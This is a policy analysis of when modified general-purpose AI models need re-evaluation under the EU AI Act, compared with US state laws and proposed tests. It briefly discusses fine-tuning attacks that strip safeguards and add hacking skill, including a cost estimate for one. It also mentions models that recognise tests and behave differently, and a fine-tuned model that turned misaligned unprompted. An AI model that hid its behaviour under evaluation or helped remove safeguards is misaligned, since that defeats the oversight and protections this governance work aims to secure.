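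None of this directly measures systemic risk. For example, a company might use 40% of a model's original training compute to train it further on Finnish legal and administrative texts. The model might become much more useful in Finland but no better at hacking or biology. The company could argue that it hadn't significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the Commission disagreed and the original model had systemic risk, the company would have to carry out a risk assessment that would probably find nothing new.

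That would be a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous modification, and some of the duties would still be useful. A company that has trained a model on that much text has good reason to publish a summary of it and have a copyright policy. The criterion also covers some large modifications that deserve attention, such as Cursor's heavily retrained Composer models, which are designed for coding, a skill closely related to cyber offence.

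### What training compute does predict

The evidence is better for using compute to compare original models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) groups models by pre-training compute and estimates a high level of performance that models in each group can reach after post-training. That level rises consistently with compute, while scores before post-training are much less regular.

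*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained models of ten sizes with compute budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, then fine-tuned them on the same number of puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with better pre-training still performed better after fine-tuning. Even the largest budget was about 1,500 times smaller than the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

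This evidence supports using total compute to decide which models need the closest scrutiny. It gives much weaker support for the one-third criterion, which concerns how much a particular model has changed. The first of these studies also found that post-training changes performance more on some tasks than on others.

A stronger defence of the criterion is that small modifications only bring out abilities the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that post-training can't elicit a capability the model didn't acquire in pre-training. On this view, 1,000 examples can have a large effect because the reasoning ability was already there. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites studies by Prakash and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning mostly enhances or lightly adjusts what a model can already do. The paper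 still treats fine-tuning as a possible way to get around compute thresholds.

If that view is right, the original provider should be able to find the hidden ability using the elicitation that the Code requires. A small modification by someone else would then reveal nothing that a good assessment had not already found.

But this argument doesn't work as well for propensities. GPT-4o could presumably write about enslaving humans before anyone fine-tuned it, and the important change was that it began to do so unprompted. The argument also assumes that the provider knows the best techniques. Researchers keep inventing new ones, so a careful assessment can miss an ability that becomes easy to bring out a year later.

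### Six cases

The table applies when the original model has systemic risk and its provider has signed the Code. "Risk rises" means that the change would undermine the original justification for accepting the model's risks.

| Change | Compute share | Effect on risk | Under the guidelines | Under the Code | Who has to evaluate the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original provider post-trains its model heavily | 50% | Hardly changes | Same model | Quick tests at trigger points; full assessment if a periodic report is due | Original provider |
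| 2. Original provider adds agent tools | 0% | Rises | Same model | Full assessment before release | Original provider |
| 3. Outside company retrains the model for hacking | 50% | Rises | Company becomes a provider | Full assessment before release, if the company signs | Outside company |
| 4. Outside company trains the model on Finnish legal texts | 50% | Hardly changes | Company meets the criterion but can argue that the change isn't significant | As in case 3, if the company is a provider | Outside company, unless its argument succeeds |
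| 5. Customer fine-tunes the model on the original provider's servers | Under 1% | Rises | Original provider is probably the modifier, so same model | Full assessment before release, if the provider has grounds to expect the change | Probably the original provider |
| 6. Outside company downloads the weights and fine-tunes them | Under 1% | Rises | Company doesn't meet the criterion, but the legal standard might still make it a provider | Original provider should have anticipated such changes; no clear duty to test this version | Nobody clearly |

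In cases 3 and 4, a company that hasn't signed the Code still has to evaluate the model under Article 55. The compute share matters little once the original provider is clearly responsible. In cases 1 and 2, for example, the provider has to do more about the new tools than about the heavy retraining.

Case 5 is less certain than it looks. The original provider can examine the customer's data and test the result, but control of the weights is only one factor in deciding who made the change. If the Commission treated the customer as the modifier, case 5 would resemble case 6.

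Under the legal standard, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's systemic risk, even with very little compute. This should resolve case 6, but the company might have to evaluate the modified model to find out whether it has changed the risk that much, and it has no duty to do so unless it is already a provider. A company that accidentally makes a customer-service model more willing to help attackers may therefore never find out, although one that deliberately trains a model to help with cyberattacks could hardly claim that it didn't know.

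An outside company could also connect the model to powerful tools without changing its weights. It would then be building an AI system, and the one-third criterion wouldn't apply. Under the Code, the original provider would have to reassess its model if other companies materially changed how they integrated it into their systems, but this duty would arise only once the provider learned of the change.

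### Why the Commission might still prefer compute

Compute has a practical advantage over any test of capability or risk because a company can estimate compute before training begins, while there is still time to change its plans or arrange an evaluation. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson described the related threshold for general-purpose models as fairly straightforward and easy for companies to assess.

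The compute share is harder for anyone outside the company to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that existing regimes lack an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or confirm that companies have disclosed every relevant training run. The AI Office can ask for records, but it must rely heavily on what the company kept. Even so, it would probably find a log of GPU-hours easier to examine than a disputed claim about how much a model's ability to plan a cyberattack had changed.

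The strongest practical argument against treating everyone who modifies a systemic-risk model as a provider is the burden on small developers. The fine-tuning in *s1* took 26 minutes, whereas the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. Under such a rule, a university group could face a month of testing for a modification that took an afternoon. The European Commission wants the "vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models without that burden.

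Some testing is less demanding. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* says a full audit of small fine-tunes like those in its experiments takes minutes to hours of compute, and argues that access to the model is a bigger obstacle. That audit measures how often a model fails at its task, which is much simpler than testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. But it weakens the assumption that the only options are a full assessment or no testing.

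Another defence is that the criterion was meant to allocate responsibility between two companies, not to detect risk, and that an allocation rule can work well even if it is unrelated to danger. This is partly right, because the criterion is a reasonable way to identify companies that have done enough training to have the staff and equipment for an evaluation.

The European Commission claims more than that, however, because it justifies the criterion partly by changes in systemic risk that the original provider can't foresee. An allocation rule also needs someone to be responsible both above and below the threshold. Below one third, that can only be the original provider, so the defence depends on how well that provider can anticipate what others will do.

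The Code requires a provider to try to protect its model against harmful fine-tuning. Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider releases the model. The Code also lists how easily attackers can remove a model's safeguards as a possible source of risk. A provider that assumed nobody would fine-tune its model would therefore fall short of the Code even before an outside company modified the weights.

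Williams and colleagues support this approach up to a point. They argue that rules should require original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, because these developers are fewer and better resourced. But they think original developers probably can't predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification, so they want policymakers to be ready to impose targeted duties on outside companies that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. (Anderljung was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.)

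### Open-weight models

A provider that keeps its weights private can still respond to a modification it failed to anticipate. It can inspect the fine-tuning data, test the customer's version, and switch it off. A provider that has published its weights can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

The Code's monitoring duties still apply. Monitoring may work for a popular variant that its maker publishes under a recognisable name, but not for a private one. The provider of an open-weight model may learn about a dangerous variant only after somebody has used it to cause harm.

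Such a discovery might not always trigger a new assessment. An incident counts under Measure 7.6 if it involves "the model or a similar model". The glossary to the Code defines a similar model as one assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A variant that no longer refuses dangerous requests has different propensities, so on a literal reading it may not qualify as a similar model. The provider would probably still have to update its Model Report, because the incident would show that its safeguards were weaker than it had claimed. A purposive reading leads to the same result.

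A new assessment could achieve much less after an open-weight model has been released. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model as possible responses to unacceptable risk, but taking an open-weight model off a website only stops new downloads from that site. Existing copies remain in use, so almost all of the protection has to come from the assessment before release.

A provider could prepare by attacking its own model. Suppose it has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to publish the weights. It fine-tunes a copy to remove the safeguards and improve its hacking skills, using 0.1% of the original compute, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, that takes about 28,000 hours on H100 chips and, at $3 an hour, costs around $84,000, which a well-organised criminal group could afford. If even this version is acceptably safe, the provider has good evidence that cheaper attacks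 of the same kind would also leave the model acceptably safe.

It has much less evidence about bigger modifications. One third of the original compute would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 9.4 million GPU-hours, costing about $28 million. A company that spent $5 million would go far beyond anything the original provider had tested, but it would use only about 6% of the original compute and so wouldn't meet the one-third criterion.

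The provider could test a more expensive attack or leave a wider safety margin. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a buffer in 2023 so that protective measures would begin before a model reached a dangerous level, and the Code's safety margin has a similar purpose. But nobody knows how much future techniques will improve a model once its weights are public, and the provider can't widen the margin after that. The provider could instead offer the model through an API first and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. The Code gives this kind of staged access as an example of a safeguard.

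All of this applies only if the original provider has to assess systemic risk. Article 55 covers any model with systemic risk, including any from developers that haven't signed the Code, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning by others. The original provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has no duty to anticipate misuse through fine-tuning. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues modified is probably an ordinary one, since its estimated training compute is about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If somebody made a model like that dangerous with a few hours of training, it isn't clear that either the original provider or the modifier would have had to test it for systemic risk, before or after the modification.

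## Other ways to decide when a changed model needs re-evaluation

Several alternatives to the compute share are in law or have been proposed. A rule could compare the model's behaviour before and after a change, have the developer judge whether the change is substantial, or use an easily checked warning sign to decide who must run a test. Williams and colleagues suggest that a rule for selecting downstream developers should track risk well, be easy to measure, be hard to game, and not cover too many developers. The one-third criterion is fairly easy to measure and covers few companies, but it tracks risk poorly, and a company can avoid it by stopping training just below the threshold.

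### Measuring the change in behaviour

The most direct alternative is to test the original and modified models and measure how differently they behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. The European Commission (2025) says the collection containing this study informed its guidelines, although the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

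Their preferred method has four steps:

1. Give the original and modified models the same tests, with questions graded by difficulty.
2. Estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains, including logical reasoning. Together, the levels form a capability profile.
3. Calculate the distance between the two profiles.
4. Treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeds a threshold.

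The domains come from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). That study was about deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so a regulator could use the same test results for that decision and for deciding whether a changed model needs re-evaluation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring a modified model's distance from the original by adding up the absolute changes in all four domains. Suppose one company raises a model's level in one domain by 0.5, and a second company then raises another domain by 0.4. The distance from the original is 0.9, but it would still be 0.5 if the regulator looked only at the largest single change. Adding up the changes therefore helps with a series of modifications, for which the one-third criterion works badly, provided that everyone compares the result with the original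 model.

The method has a weakness as a safety rule because the distance ignores direction. A model that loses 0.9 of a level counts as just as new as one that gains it. The method also ignores changes in a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these, and hence the model's risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work.

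Their other method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models would have. Suppose both versions get 70% of four-option questions right and give the same answer to 88% of all the questions. Two independent models with that accuracy would agree on 52%, including wrong answers that happened to match. CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.75. The two versions give different answers to 12% of the questions, even though they have the same accuracy and so might have identical capability profiles.

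The full version of CAPA uses the probability that a model gives to each answer option. A simpler version uses only the chosen answers but predicts less well how the models will behave elsewhere. Neither is well suited to long practical tasks, such as breaking into a test network.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their wide range of abilities. Comparing answers is better at detecting a change in one field, if the regulator knows which field to test. That seems more useful for systemic risk, since a dangerous change may affect only one field.

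Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold for either method because they consider that a policy choice. They also exclude better prompts, new tools and agent software, which change the system around a model rather than the model itself, but these changes can require a full assessment under the Code.

### Using a proxy, and checking that it works

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as cost, compute, and the amount and variety of training data. They don't assume that any of these predicts a change in behaviour, and they propose an experiment to find out:

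1. Choose a type of modification and the measures that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the measures predict the movement well enough, set a threshold for them that corresponds to the threshold for the profiles.

In their example, researchers would store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision (quantisation) and measure how much each model changed.

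The Commission could test the one-third criterion in the same way, but its guidelines don't report such a test. The results might not support a single figure for every kind of training. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some fine-tuning methods achieve the same change with less compute than others, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

The guidelines leave some room for behavioural tests. In a footnote, the European Commission says it may in future consider benchmarks when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It also wants any new criterion to be relatively easy to use, "especially for smaller actors". The footnote doesn't mention modifications, so applying benchmarks to them would be a further step. For models with systemic risk, Article 51(3) already lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

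### The Act's test for high-risk systems

The Act already has a rule for changes to high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

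*Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes that can matter, including new data sources, a new interface and revised instructions for the people who supervise the system. Many of these use no training compute. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law treats a substantially modified system as a new one. The provider has to make the first judgement, and the authorities can disagree.

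The definition sets no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. These figures do not settle whether the change requires a new conformity assessment, which is a legal question.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't substantial if it was "predetermined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and included in the technical documentation. For example, a hospital system that retrains every month on new patient records needs no new assessment if its provider documented the retraining in advance and the initial assessment covered the expected changes in accuracy. If the provider designed and assessed the system for adults, extending it to children probably requires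 a new assessment.

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the rule would work for general-purpose models. These models have no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so the part of the definition about intended purpose can't apply to them. The part about compliance doesn't help decide when a model is new, because it only refers back to the Act's requirements. The exception would also be hard to use, because a provider would have to set reliable limits in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon.

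This also weakens the Commission's foreseeability argument for the one-third criterion. If nobody can reliably limit the effects of small modifications in advance either, foreseeability is not a reason to set the threshold so high.

The EU's Machinery Regulation may offer a better test. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the regulation treats a change as substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. That test doesn't depend on an intended purpose, but somebody would still have to assess a modified AI model to find out whether the risk had increased.

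### California and New York

Two American states use the phrase "substantially modified" in laws on the most advanced models. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications.

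The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish their criteria.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must describe their approach "in detail". If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office can also make rules under the Act. It might use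 that power to clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

In both states, the developer writes its own criteria for re-evaluation and then has to follow them. This resembles the Code, under which a Signatory lists in advance the conditions that would end its justification. But a Signatory gives its list to the AI Office, while a large American developer has to publish its criteria, although it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. An outsider could therefore check an update against the published criteria. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the criteria, however, so a developer can make them vague.

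Neither law explicitly requires new tests after a substantial modification. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, so the amount of testing depends largely on what that framework requires.

These laws probably don't cover small downstream modifiers. Both define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model with 10^22 FLOP has not used 10^26 itself. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are outside New York's definition, but that passage doesn't discuss fine-tuning. The laws could also be read to count the original training run towards the modifier's total, but that would make everyone who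 fine-tunes a large enough model a frontier developer, which seems unlikely to be what either legislature wanted.

### A risk test for downstream developers

Williams and colleagues propose a test aimed specifically at companies that modify other developers' models. It asks up to three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If they don't, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
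3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it has duties too.

Regulators could list warning signs for the last question, including an explicit warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators might at first set the cutoff for heavy compute use at 10% of the compute threshold that brings original models under the rules. For the EU's systemic-risk duties, that would be 10^24 FLOP.

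A modifier covered by the test would have to register with the authorities and show either that the modification doesn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier has taken effective steps to reduce the risk. It wouldn't necessarily have to repeat the original developer's work. Showing that the original safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) still holds for the modified model could be enough.

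The test tracks risk much better than compute alone does, but it relies on the modifier's honesty and knowledge. A company that never tests its model has less reason to believe anything is wrong. Williams and colleagues accept that leaving this judgement to the developer is a limitation, but they think the variety of possible modifications makes some flexibility necessary.

### A cheap signal followed by a short test

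A two-stage rule would depend less on the modifier's own judgement. Certain modifications would trigger a short standard test, and only a worrying result would lead to a full evaluation. Signatories already do something similar at their trigger points, but no such rule applies to outside companies whose modifications fall below the one-third threshold.

Other industries sort changes in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe how companies in the EU must notify medicines regulators of minor changes to an approved drug but need approval before making major ones. In aviation, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft, and a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate.

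Suppose companies fine-tune a powerful model 10,000 times in a year, and 20 of the resulting versions are dangerous. The short test flags 90% of dangerous versions and 2% of harmless ones. The table uses invented figures to compare three possible first signals and show why the choice matters.

| Who takes the short test | Short tests | Full evaluations | Dangerous versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
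| Everyone | 10,000 | About 218 | 18 of 20 |
| Modifiers that use over 1% of the original compute (300 versions, 5 dangerous) | 300 | About 10 | 4 or 5 of 20 |
| Modifiers that use over 1%, or train on hacking or weapons data (600 versions, 16 dangerous) | 600 | About 26 | 14 or 15 of 20 |

A better short test can't find the 15 dangerous versions that a compute signal excludes at the start. Asking about training data as well identifies many of them with little extra effort. But Williams and colleagues note that it may be impossible to clearly separate data about biological weapons from data about ordinary biology, and the same is probably true of hacking and defensive security. A company could also describe its data misleadingly, and a regulator might not find out until after an incident.

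### How tests can miss a change

Every rule based on test results depends on the quality of the tests. An easy benchmark soon becomes useless for comparison. If the original model already solves 195 of 200 tasks, even a perfect modified model can improve by only 2.5 percentage points. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a modified model that gives the same answers as the original on tasks up to a certain difficulty but does far better at the next level. A test that stops just below that level would show no difference between the two models.

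Poor elicitation can hide a change too. A company might fine-tune a model to work with its own agent software, then test it with simple prompts and find no improvement. It would also have a motive to test badly, because a low score would spare it a full evaluation. The Code requires a provider's full evaluation to meet demanding standards for elicitation, but thousands of small companies could hardly be expected to put the same effort into a short test.

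Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Comparing the old and new versions doesn't necessarily remove this error, because fine-tuning can change how easily a model recognises a test, and the new version might look safer only because it has become better at this. If the questions are public, a modifier could also train its model to refuse those questions. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the questions secret and running the test itself, but it would have to pay for the computing and staff.

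Another disadvantage of testing is that it can't be done until the modified model exists, whereas compute can be estimated beforehand. By then the company has paid for the modification and may have promised the product to customers. Cost is a bigger problem for small companies than for large ones, and Williams and colleagues warn that some might leave the market or ignore the rules.

### One fine-tune under each rule

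Suppose a developer that has signed the Code trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer considers the risks acceptable if the model completes no more than 45% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and it completes 30%. A small security company downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on solved hacking exercises, using 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.01% of the original compute. The new version completes 50% of the tasks. Its other abilities and its safeguards hardly change, and the company publishes the new weights under its own name.

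| Rule | What it measures | Main cost | Does it catch the fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third criterion | Share of training compute | A calculation | No |
| Legal standard in the guidelines | Significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk | A case-by-case judgement, probably with tests | Possibly, if the Commission learns of it |
| The Code | Whether the original justification still holds | A full assessment | Only through the original provider, once it learns of the change |
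| Capability profiles | Broad changes in four domains | Graded tests of both versions | Probably not |
| Comparing answers | Changes on chosen questions | Benchmarks for both versions | Possibly, if the questions cover hacking |
| Substantial modification under the Act | Compliance or intended purpose | A new conformity assessment | No, because it covers AI systems and not models |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer's own criteria | A public report | Probably not, because the company isn't a frontier developer |
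| Test by Williams and colleagues | Altered safeguards, or other reasons to suspect unacceptable risk | Registration and evidence of safety | Probably, because the company trained the model for hacking |
| Two-stage rule based on compute | Compute, then a short test | Little for most companies | No, if the signal is 1% of the original compute |
| Two-stage rule that also covers training data | Compute or type of data, then a short test | A short test for more companies | Yes, if the company reports its data and the test covers hacking |

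A competent short test would easily detect the 20-point rise in this case, which is about four standard errors on 200 tasks and about two on 50. The difficulty is getting the company to run the test.

The result would be different if the original developer had made the same change. The 50% score is above the developer's own limit, so the Code would require a full assessment before release. In California, the developer would have to publish a new transparency report if the update met its criteria for a substantial modification.

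The case is harder when a company fine-tunes the same model to answer customers' questions and accidentally weakens its safeguards. The second question proposed by Williams and colleagues covers only intentional or knowing changes, and the third depends on the company having some reason for concern. Customer-service data wouldn't trigger the two-stage rule either. Of the rules considered here, only requiring everyone to run a short test would be likely to find the problem before release, and only if the test checked how the model responds to dangerous requests.
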